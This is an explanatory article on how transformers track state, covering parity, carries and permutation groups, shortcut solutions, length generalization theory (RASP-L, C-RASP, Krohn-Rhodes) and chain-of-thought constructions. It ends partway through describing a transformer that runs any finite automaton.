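# Scratchpads, chain of thought and looped transformers: from shortcuts to general algorithms

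## Transformers, automata and the tasks used to test for a general rule

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols) and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential operations per prediction whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Many computations need more steps as the input gets longer, such as adding two numbers by hand or following five people through a series of room changes.

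Researchers have two main ways to give a transformer more sequential steps. One is to have the model write intermediate results before its answer. Any such text is a chain of thought, and a scratchpad is the case where training has taught the model a set format for it. The other is to build a looped transformer, which applies one block of layers, with the same weights, several times to its own internal vectors. It is an open question whether the added steps lead a model to learn a general rule, meaning a procedure that is correct at every input length, instead of a shortcut. A shortcut gets the final result in far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols. Some shortcuts are fully correct, but the ones transformers learn in training tend to fail on inputs longer than those in the training data.

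### How a transformer produces a token

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The layers then update these vectors, called hidden states. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. For each position, attention computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the position's vector. The feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one.

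A transformer layer uses the same weights at every position, which is why the model can take inputs of different lengths. Different layers have different weights, and *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) stresses this by calling the architecture non-recurrent. If a task needs the same update a hundred times in a row, an ordinary transformer that performed one update per layer would have to learn that update separately in each of a hundred layers.

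A longer input gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. In one run through L layers, information travels at most L steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) observes that an ordinary transformer can gain depth only by producing a token and reading it back as input, so writing T tokens amounts to T runs in sequence.

Feeding a token back and looping a block return different information to the bottom of the network. With written text, results from the top layer reach the first layer only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits per run for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The token is added at the end of the text, where every later position can attend to it and a person can read it. A looped transformer returns the whole hidden state of every position to the start of the shared block, and each application of the block is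 one pass. The sequence does not grow and the intermediate results do not have to fit into a single token, but a person has to decode them from the vectors.

### Semiautomata and the parity of 1011

To find out whether a model has learned a general rule, researchers need tasks whose rule they know exactly. Semiautomata supply them. A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a table δ that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. From a starting state q₀ it moves, at each input symbol σₜ, according to

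qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

State tracking means computing the semiautomaton's state after a sequence of inputs. Liu and colleagues ask for the state after every input and call this task simulation. Their examples include a two-state memory cell, a walker on a small grid, and a Rubik's Cube, where the inputs are the six face rotations.

The smallest interesting case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The automaton has two states, 0 for an even number of ones so far and 1 for an odd number, and its transition table has four entries.

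| Current state | Input symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next state is the exclusive or (XOR) of the other two columns, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The table is a general rule because applying its four rows, one lookup per symbol, gives the final state for a bit string of any length.

For the string 1011, the automaton starts in state 0. The first 1 moves it to state 1, the 0 leaves it there, the next 1 moves it back to state 0, and the last 1 moves it to state 1. The running states are 1, 1, 0, 1, so the answer is "odd". This takes four look-ups, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

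One can also find the parity by counting the ones. The string has three, and three is odd. This calculation needs no running state, and a transformer can do it in very few layers. An attention layer that puts equal weight on all four positions gets an average of 3/4, which at length four means three ones. The feed-forward part must then determine whether the count is odd or even. In the constant-depth construction that Liu and colleagues give for parity and related tasks, this is the only component whose width has to grow with the input length, and it doesn't have to grow if the network may use a periodic function such as a sine.

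A looped transformer can compute the parity of a row of bits with one shift and one XOR per pass. The last position can hold a running result that starts at 0. In each pass, the network XORs the last bit of the row into the running result and moves the row one place to the right.

| Pass | Row at the start of the pass | Last symbol | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |
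| 2 | 0101 | 1 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0001 | 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |

Attention can do the shift, since each position only copies its left neighbour, and the feed-forward part can do the XOR. The running results (1, 0, 0, 1) differ from the states in the table because the loop takes the symbols from the right-hand end, but the final value is the same because the order of the bits does not affect parity. A longer string needs more of the same passes, so the loop is also a general rule, provided that the number of passes grows with the number of symbols.

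### Carries and permutations

When two numbers are added, the state is the carry and the inputs are the columns of digits, taken from the right. For 478 + 356, the units give 8 + 6 = 14, so the model writes 4 and carries 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1, and the hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, for a total of 834. A column whose two digits add up to 8 or less always clears the carry, one that adds up to 10 or more always sets it, and one that adds up to exactly 9 passes the incoming carry along. Long runs of columns that add up to 9 are the hard cases, because changing the last digit can change every digit of the answer. For example, 5,555 + 4,444 is 9,999, but 5,555 + 4,445 is 10,000. The semiautomaton leaves out two complications of ordinary text, which puts the highest digit first and requires the model to work out which digits belong to the same column.

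Tracking permutations is a harder task. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave models a list of five people, each in a different room, followed by up to 1,000 lines stating that two of them had swapped rooms, and then asked who was where. Five people can occupy five rooms in 120 ways, and the 120 rearrangements form a group called S5. The 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce form a smaller group, A5. The word problem for either group is to work out the product of a sequence of its rearrangements.

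The order of the swaps now matters. Ann, Ben and Cy start in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If Ann and Ben swap first, and then Ben and Cy swap, Ann ends up in room 2. In the opposite order, she ends up in room 3. Counting how often each swap occurred is therefore not enough to work out who is in which room.

Still, dependence on order alone does not make the task hard. The result of combining rearrangements of three or four items also depends on their order, but the groups they form are solvable, which means they can be broken down into counters modulo 2 and modulo 3, stacked so that each counter's input depends on the ones before it. A5 is the only group with fewer than 120 elements that cannot be broken down into stacked counters.

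*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts all finite state tracking into four nested levels, each with a counterpart in ordinary programming. The tasks above fit into these levels as follows.

| Level | What an input can do to the state | Programming counterpart | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Write a value once, for good | Define a constant | Has a 1 occurred yet? |
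| Aperiodic | Overwrite it with a new value | Reassign a variable | The carry in addition |
| Soluble (solvable) | Change it by reference to itself | x = x + 5 | Parity |
| General finite | Exchange it with another value | Swap x and y | Products in S5 and A5 |

### Which of these tasks fit into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each input length has its own circuit, and a circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may take any number of inputs and include threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. In NC1, gates take at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also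 in NC1.

Parity is easy for threshold circuits. One layer of gates tests whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. For 1011, the tests up to three succeed and the test for four fails, so the count is exactly three, and a further gate or two can check whether the count is odd. The depth is the same for every string length. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size without threshold gates can add but cannot compute parity, so by this measure carries are easier than parity.

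Products in S5 can be computed in NC1, because one can multiply neighbours in pairs. A thousand swaps become 500 products, then 250, and after ten rounds a single one. Computing them is also as hard as any problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem of S5, like that of A5, is NC1-complete, which means that a very simple translation turns every problem in the class into it.

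The proof uses products of permutations to simulate logic gates. A product represents "false" if it leaves all five items in place and "true" if it equals a fixed cycle through all five. The product a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹ expresses "P and Q", where a and its inverse appear only if P is true, and b and its inverse only if Q is true. If either statement is false, any remaining factors cancel. If both are true, a suitable choice of a and b makes the product another cycle through all five items, which can serve as input to the next gate. "Not" takes only one extra multiplication. Each level of gates makes the product about four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a product of polynomial length. The construction fails in a solvable group, because nested products of this form always leave everything in place after a fixed number of levels.

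According to a 2023 theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, as He and colleagues state it, a TC0 circuit can compute the result of any single run of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the network's numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. That precision is enough to represent a position in the text or an average over all of it. If the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow, the transformer can handle only the r-trivial level, or that level and part of the aperiodic one, depending on how one models rounding.

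So if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer of this kind can compute S5 products correctly at every length in a single run. Written steps and loops can avoid this limit because they let the number of sequential steps grow with the input. For A5, He and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. If its word problem is hard for TC0, the best accuracy that any single run can reach on long random products is practically the guessing rate of one in sixty.

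Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Several famous conjectures in complexity theory were settled in the autumn of 2026, but not this one. On 6 October OpenAI released proofs of the unique games conjecture and of the full derandomization of logarithmic space, both of which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which many other hardness results had depended, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

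The papers closest to the question still treat whether TC0 and NC1 differ as open. In *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, dated 3 November, Göller and Manuel (2026) note that if the two classes differ, some finite-state task must separate them, but they report no such separation. On 18 November Lee still called TC0 ≠ NC1 a standard conjecture. General tools for proving that circuits must be large remain weak. In *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) give about 3.5n gates as the best known lower bound on unrestricted circuits for any problem solvable in polynomial time. The fate of the exponential time hypothesis is a reason not to treat TC0 ≠ NC1 as established. But even if the two classes were equal, the constant-depth circuits for S5 could be enormous, and nothing guarantees that training would find them.

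### Longer inputs as the test

A model shows length generalization if it answers correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Accuracy at the training lengths cannot show that a model has learned a general rule. Suppose that training covers bit strings of up to 20 symbols, and that a network has learned to count the ones and has stored which counts from 0 to 20 are odd. It gives the right parity for all 2,097,150 such strings, but it has no stored entry for a 40-bit string with 27 ones. It would still be right on a 40-bit string with nine ones, so a good test needs inputs whose counts, as well as lengths, exceed the training range.

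Chance accuracy also differs between tasks. Random guessing is right half the time on parity but only once in 120 on S5. With few test items, a fixed answer can score well above chance by luck. Lee used five documents of 1,000 swaps each, and one happened to end in its starting arrangement, so the answer "nobody moved" scored one out of five.

How long a mistake lasts depends on the task. In addition, a wrong carry lasts only until the next column whose digits do not add up to 9. In parity and S5, no input resets the state, so one mistake normally makes every later state wrong. Lee saw this in a system where a small model read the events and an ordinary lookup table multiplied them. A single misreading at event 278 left the state wrong at every position through event 43,687. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing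 1,000 steps without a mistake.

A model that fails on longer inputs has not learned the general rule, but the limits described by circuit classes may not be the cause. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, for the product of two permutations. It was right in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. A constant-depth circuit can compute the product of two permutations, and Lee cautions that a bound about unlimited lengths does not establish why a model errs on a particular finite input.

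The same gap appears in models trained directly on state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a benchmark with sequences of up to 64,000 state changes. Transformers trained on its data failed to learn the general finite level even at the training lengths, as expected from the theory. They also failed to generalize to longer sequences on the r-trivial level, even though a fixed stack of layers can represent a rule for that level that is correct at every length. Models with recurrent components, which carry a state from one token to the next, generalized fully on the r-trivial, aperiodic and soluble levels.

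## What a shortcut is and why it breaks on longer inputs

Transformers that fail on longer inputs are often nearly perfect at the lengths they trained on, so they must have learned something that works at those lengths. Liu and colleagues call it a shortcut and define the term by depth. They consider a family of networks for a given semiautomaton, with one network for each input length T that outputs the correct state sequence for every input of that length. The family is a shortcut if its depth is o(T), which means that depth divided by T goes to zero as T grows. A family with log₂ T layers is a shortcut, as is one with five layers at every length, but a family with one layer per symbol, each applying the transition table once, is not.

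Under this definition, every network in the family is correct on every input of its own length. But the networks for 40 and 80 symbols can have entirely different weights, and the definition doesn't specify what the 40-symbol network would do with 80 symbols.

If shortcuts were defined by depth alone, the definition would include some useless families of networks. A constant-depth network could store the answer for every possible input, but for strings of 100 bits it would need about 10³⁰ entries. A network with √T layers could use a stored table to perform √T transitions per layer, but its width would grow exponentially in √T. Liu and colleagues therefore look only for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in T and in the numbers of states and symbols.

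Elsewhere in machine learning, "shortcut" usually means a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks shows the difference. A model reads a string of a's and b's and reports at each position whether the string so far consists of whole repetitions of abab. If every training string just repeats abab, the answer is yes at every fourth position, and the model can get it from the position number without reading the letters. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on a version in which about half the strings were random.

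Counting the ones in a bit string is different, because parity is a function of the count. The two meanings of "shortcut" overlap when a model has only partly learned a shortcut. The model then relies on an intermediate quantity, such as the count, but the training data don't cover all of that quantity's values.

### Composing transition functions in pairs

To save sequential steps, a network must start processing symbol t before it has the state at t − 1. It can do this by treating each input symbol as a function from states to states, because two neighbouring functions can be combined without knowing the current state. In parity, for example, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep", and two flips in a row combine into a keep whatever the starting state.

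Each position starts with the function for its own symbol. In the first layer, it combines this function with the one immediately to its left. In the second layer, it combines the result with the result two places to its left, and in later layers with those four and then eight places to its left. The string 1011 takes two layers.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
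| Input symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Function at the start | flip | keep | flip | flip |
| After layer 1 | flip | flip | flip | keep |
| After layer 2 | flip | flip | keep | flip |

Applying the last row to the starting state 0 gives 1, 1, 0, 1, the same running states that the automaton produces one symbol at a time. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, and ten are enough for 1,000.

In Liu and colleagues' construction, each layer has two attention heads. One copies the function at the current position, and the other copies the function 1 place back in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. The feed-forward part then composes the two. With |Q| states, a function is a list of |Q| numbers, and a feed-forward width of |Q|² + |Q| is enough. For the 120 arrangements in S5, that is 14,520 units. The construction works for every semiautomaton, solvable or not. But a network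 built for 64 symbols has six layers, so on a string of 128 symbols its last position would combine the functions for only the last 64.

### Counters and memory units in a fixed number of layers

A transformer can simulate some automata without needing more layers as the input grows. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that one can build any finite semiautomaton as a cascade of simple groups and memory units, like the stacked counters of a solvable group. For a solvable automaton, the only groups needed are counters modulo a prime. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer can simulate a counter or a memory unit for all T positions at once.

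A walker starts at place 0 on a ring of four places, numbered 0 to 3, and follows two instructions, "advance" and "reverse". The order matters because a reversal changes the direction of later advances. Suppose the instructions are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance. The first layer counts the reversals before each advance, modulo 2, and gets 0, 0, 1, 0, so the directions are +1, +1, −1, +1. The second layer adds these modulo 4 and gets 2, the walker's final position. Both layers compute sums over earlier positions, which attention does in parallel at any length.

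A memory unit holds the last value written to it, and some inputs write nothing, so the attention layer has to find the most recent write. Liu and colleagues score each earlier position j by j/T and subtract 1 if its symbol writes nothing, so that the latest write has the highest score. The scores of neighbouring positions can differ by only 1/T, so the network has to multiply the scores by a factor on the order of T log T to concentrate attention on one position.

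For a solvable automaton, the whole cascade has a depth of order |Q|² log |Q|, which doesn't depend on the input length T. The width can be exponential in the number of states, and the theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but gives no way to find it. Special cases can need far fewer layers. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues' construction uses two layers, however long the line is. One layer adds up the moves, and the other finds the last time the walker was at a wall, where the sum has to restart. In a four-layer model they trained on this task, the first layer did spread its attention evenly, and some heads in the last layer picked out the moments when the walker was at a wall. They could interpret only a few simple models in this way.

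Non-solvable automata are the exception. The limit on S5 products applies to all of them, so no fixed depth is enough at polynomial width unless TC0 equals NC1. The smallest non-solvable automaton has five states, as Liu and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper. It is like tracking one person through five rooms while the occupants trade places three at a time. The bound does not apply at length 100, where seven layers of pairwise composition are enough.

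Each of these general constructions depends on T. As T grows, pairwise composition needs more layers and the memory unit needs larger weights. The counter needs feed-forward units for every possible sum, and its position vectors contain the term log(2T − t). A correct shallow network exists for 100 symbols and a different one for 200, so there is no reason to expect training on 100 symbols to produce the second.

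### What training found at length 100

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata. These included counters modulo 2 through 8, the ring walker, two walled lines, a bracket-matching task, and the permutation groups A4, S4, A5 and S5. Every sequence had 100 random symbols, and the models were trained to predict the state at every position. For each semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same length. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible bit strings of that length and the models trained on at most five million sequences, so they could not have reached this accuracy by memorizing whole inputs.

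The median run was often much worse than the best one. The table shows the percentage of correct states for both.

| Task | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Ring walker, four places | 98.0 / 63.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| A5 | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| S5 | 11.8 / 11.0 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Some runs made progress and then lost it as training continued. Adding layers could also hurt performance. On a task that tracks three parities at once, the best run scored 100% with five layers but only 80.6% with 16, and the median score with 16 layers was 48.4%.

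The depth needed in training does not fully match the theory either. A4 is solvable and A5 is not, yet the transformer passed 99% accuracy on A5 with seven layers and needed ten on A4. Liu and colleagues suspect that the 60 states of A5 give more informative labels than the 12 of A4. In another experiment, they hid a random share of the state labels during training. On S5, the transformer's accuracy dropped as labels became rarer, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, lost no accuracy.

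### Why parity fails on longer strings

To test whether models learn a general rule for parity, Liu and colleagues trained them on 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested the models on 40-bit strings with between 5% and 95% ones, and separately on strings of 8 to 128 bits. In both tests, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the inputs became less like the training data, while the LSTM made no errors.

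A model that counts the ones and has learned which counts are odd would fail in this way. With fair bits, the number of ones in a string of length T has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2. At length 100, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. A count of 75 or more is at least five standard deviations above the mean and occurs in about three of every ten million strings, so five million training strings would contain one or two. At length 200, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7, so more than 99.9% of strings have at least 75 ones. Typical counts at this length are near 100, and these effectively never occur in training at length 100.

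The answer changes each time the count rises by one, so the answers for neighbouring counts don't help. A network that has fitted 50 as even, 51 as odd and 52 as even has fitted a zigzag, and an ordinary feed-forward layer needs extra units for each further bend.

The gap is even wider at the length Liu and colleagues used. Strings of 128 fair bits contain 64 ones on average, which is more than a 40-bit string can hold. A 40-bit string with 95% ones has about 38, and fewer than one in a billion fair strings of that length have at least that many.

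This account does not by itself explain why the models did worse on low counts than on high ones. A 40-bit string with only two ones should be easy, since the model has to give the parity after every symbol and so meets a count of two in nearly every training string. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that low counts in training come almost entirely from the beginnings of strings, so the model has learned to connect the count with the position. When they added a random offset to the position numbers during training, accuracy on low counts improved a good deal. So part of the failure does come from a spurious correlation, even though the computation itself is valid.

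The random offsets, which ran up to 400 and so covered every position in the tests, also improved accuracy on longer strings. Removing the position information had a similar effect. Neither change made the models perfect, so unfamiliar positions cannot fully explain the errors. Unfamiliar counts probably explain the rest, though Liu and colleagues call their evidence for counting "not absolutely conclusive". They inferred it from the pattern of errors, without examining the weights.

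### Writing the states down, with a bias to recent tokens

Liu and colleagues also found a fix. They put the correct state after each input symbol in the training text, so that 1011 became 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, and trained the model to predict only the states. At test time, the model writes a state, reads it back along with the next input, and writes the next state, so each prediction requires a single look-up in the transition table.

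This scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings. The original bits are still in the text, so attention can skip the written states and count the 1s as before. Adding a recency bias, a penalty on attention scores that grows with distance, pushes the model towards the current input and the previous state, which are all the rule needs. With both the scratchpad and the bias, models trained on 40 symbols kept perfect accuracy up to length 128 on parity and bracket matching. For parity, this held at every proportion of 1s.

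A recency bias without the scratchpad should not help with parity, where the answer depends on the first bit as much as on the last. Using both fixes the failure on longer inputs but loses the shortcut's speed, because the model goes back to one sequential step per symbol.

### Shallow solutions that do generalize

Some ordinary transformers trained on short inputs handle long ones without such help, which would not happen if low depth were the problem. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a standard transformer to count from one number to another, for example to continue "2 5 >" with "2 3 4 5" and a stop symbol. After training on sequences of up to 50 tokens, it was almost perfect at length 100.

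The model can follow the same short procedure for each token. It looks up the two endpoints and the last number written. It stops if that number is the upper endpoint and otherwise writes the next number. Attention finds the relevant tokens at any distance, so the same weights can work for 50 tokens and for 100. The test includes no new numbers, since the training sequences had random endpoints between 0 and 155.

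Zhou and colleagues turned this observation into a conjecture about which tasks transformers can generalize on. They describe algorithms in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can transform each token separately or move information between positions as attention does, but it cannot contain loops or branches. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L, and the training data is diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

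The conjecture is based on a toy model in which training finds the shortest RASP-L program that agrees with the data. In the experiments, models generalized to inputs ten tokens longer than those in training on tasks with a short program, but not on tasks for which the researchers could find no such program. Models failed on plain parity but generalized when given a suitable scratchpad. The researchers present the conjecture as a predictive tool and do not claim that trained weights resemble the compiled program.

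Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that the conjecture relies on RASP-L, which has no complete formal definition. When nobody finds a short program for a task, it is therefore hard to tell whether none exists or nobody has looked hard enough.

### Counting and comparing: C-RASP

Huang and colleagues replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language small enough that they could prove theorems about it. A C-RASP program runs a fixed list of operations at every position of the string. It can test which symbol is there, combine true-or-false values, count the positions so far at which some condition holds, add and subtract counts, and check whether one count is at most as large as another. One version also lets conditions refer to a fixed neighbourhood, such as the previous position, or to a repeating pattern, such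 as every second position.

Here, in words, is their program for deciding whether a string contains "ab".

1. Check whether the previous position holds an a.
2. Mark the current position if it holds a b and step 1 succeeded.
3. Count the marks so far.
4. Accept if the count is at least 1.

On "bbab", the program marks the last position, gets a count of 1, and accepts. The same program works on a string of ten thousand letters. The depth is constant, so a family of networks that runs this program on ever longer strings is a shortcut by Liu and colleagues' definition, but it is also a general rule.

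C-RASP can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, because that takes one comparison. A network can do the same by averaging +1 for each a and −1 for each b and checking the sign, which has the same meaning for counts that never came up in training. C-RASP has no operation that returns the remainder of a count, so parity would need a new case for every count. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with the positional conditions.

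They also prove that an idealized form of training generalizes on every task with a C-RASP program. For each n, the learner considers transformers that have room for n tokens and are correct on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one close to the simplest. The measure of simplicity combines the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that arises from position alone. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. This works because the simplicity measure leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length.

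Real training, by contrast, uses a sample of the inputs, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the simplest solution. The theorem also does not give the n at which generalization starts. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general, although tight exponential bounds exist for a fragment with finite precision. The same paper still calls the framework the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know of. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for the question and uses an extension that has a similar guarantee when the vocabulary grows with the length.

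C-RASP has predicted length generalization well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 150. They had C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proofs that none exists for the other four. The models generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. Circuit classes could not have predicted this, since all 17 languages lie in TC0. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes the same point about TC0 and uses C-RASP to explain an older finding that transformers keep making stray errors when they have to recall the last value written to a memory unit.

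### Which finite-state tasks generalize

That memory unit, one of the two building blocks in the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, has no C-RASP program, and neither does any counter with a modulus. So the proof that fixed-depth networks exist for solvable automata builds them from parts that transformers do not learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. The carry in addition is also a memory unit, and Huang and colleagues prove separately that the idealized learner cannot learn to add numbers of arbitrary length.

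The theory needed other building blocks, which Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) supplied in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They show that the regular languages in C-RASP are those that can be built by cascading bracket-matching tasks of bounded depth. They also give an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in this class. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, the set of distinct effects that strings can have on the automaton.

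Their leading example is a pair of languages that look almost alike, (ab+bbaa)\* and (ab+aabb)\*. Strings in the first consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the second consist of the blocks ab and aabb. Only the first has a C-RASP program, and trained transformers generalized only on the first.

We can see why by keeping a running balance, the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the first language, the block ab takes the balance from 0 to 1 and back, and the block bbaa takes it from 0 through −1, −2 and −1 back to 0. At −1, the balance alone doesn't determine the next letter, which must be b on the way down and a on the way back. A second counter, the number of b's read at balance −1 minus the number of a's read there, distinguishes the two cases. It is 0 on the way down, 1 on the way back, and 0 again after the block. The block ab never reaches −1 and so doesn't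 change this counter, which therefore stays between 0 and 1 in a string of any length.

In the second language, both blocks pass through balance 1. The block aabb visits balances 1, 2, 1 and 0. On the first visit to 1 the next letter may be a or b, but on the second it must be b. The corresponding counter is the number of a's read at balance 1 minus the number of b's read there. Each aabb leaves the counter where it started, but each ab lowers it by one. After a hundred ab blocks it is at −100, and its value no longer distinguishes the first visit from the second. Yang and colleagues' decision procedure confirms that no other arrangement of counters avoids the problem.

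Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. They trained models to output the automaton's state on strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 500. The models received no position information. A blank symbol followed each letter so that the models could not read the state off the latest letter, which would make a question such as "is the last letter a b?" trivial. Accuracy stayed near perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after 50 letters for the others. The pattern held in the 100 languages where they tried ten times more training data, and in a further set of 50 more complex languages where they trained on strings of up to 200 letters.

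For each language, Yang and colleagues kept the model configuration that did best at the longest test range among those that were perfect at the training lengths. Because this selection favoured success, the failures are more convincing, but the successes are weaker evidence about a typical training run. This may partly explain why the StateBench results differ on the easiest tasks. Every r-trivial language has a C-RASP program, and Yang and colleagues' models generalized on these languages, but the transformers in StateBench, which uses much longer sequences, did not.

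The theory covers ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers and, in Yang and colleagues' version, no position information. Transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate every finite automaton, including S5. Yang and colleagues say it is still unknown which regular languages these transformers learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs.

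## What a transformer can compute once it writes steps or repeats layers

A transformer can track S5 at every input length if it either writes steps or repeats layers. A fixed stack of layers cannot do this unless TC0 equals NC1. Theorists have worked out how many written tokens or passes various tasks need, often by constructing the weights by hand. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

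### How a written token adds depth

When a transformer writes an intermediate result as a token, the result re-enters at the first layer and can pass through all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. This only works if the token carries the result, which is how the paper explains why, in an older experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once.

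A transformer with a constant number of layers can provably simulate any circuit of T gates by writing on the order of T tokens, one per gate. The gates are ordered so that each depends only on earlier values. The position vector at each place in the text stores the next gate's type and the places of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the resulting bit.

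A transformer can evaluate the circuit "x₂ and not x₁" by writing the output of one gate at a time. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 0 at place 1 and x₂ = 1 at place 2. The position vector at place 2 holds the instruction "NOT, input 1", so the model writes 1 at place 3. The position vector at place 3 holds "AND, inputs 2 and 3", so the model writes 1 again, which is the answer. A circuit with a thousand gates in a row would need more tokens but no more layers.

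With polynomially many tokens, the theorem covers every problem that has polynomial-size circuits. But the circuit is stored in the position vectors, and inputs of 100 and 200 bits have different circuits. The theorem therefore provides a separate network for each input length, rather than one rule that works for all lengths.

### A transformer that runs any finite automaton

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) constructs a transformer that runs a given automaton with the same weights at every input length. The text begins with a start marker and the n input symbols. The model then writes the starting state q₀, one state for each input symbol, and a final token indicating whether the automaton accepts the input.

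To write state qₖ, the model needs the previous state, which is the token it has just written, and the k-th symbol, which is n places further back. It finds the symbol by counting, because n varies and so it cannot learn a fixed distance to look back.

1. At the j-th input symbol, an attention head averages over all earlier positions, with the value 1 at the start marker and 0 elsewhere. There are j earlier positions, so the average is 1/j.
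2. At the written state qₖ₋₁, another head averages over only the start marker and the earlier written states. There are k of these, so the average is 1/k.
3. A further head attends to the input symbol whose fraction equals 1/k, which is the k-th symbol.
4. The feed-forward network looks up δ(qₖ₋₁, σₖ) in the transition table, and the model writes the result.

To compute the parity of 1011, the model first writes the state 0. The fraction at that position is 1, which points to the first input symbol. That symbol is 1, so the next state is 1. The next three fractions, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, point to the symbols 0, 1 and 1, so the model writes the states 1, 0 and 1.

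Step 3 needs a trick because attention scores are products, and the product of 1/k and 1/j is largest at j = 1, whatever k is. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use what they call a layer-norm hash, which turns each fraction x into a vector of length one in the direction (x, 1). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise. The network can compute these vectors with layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector.

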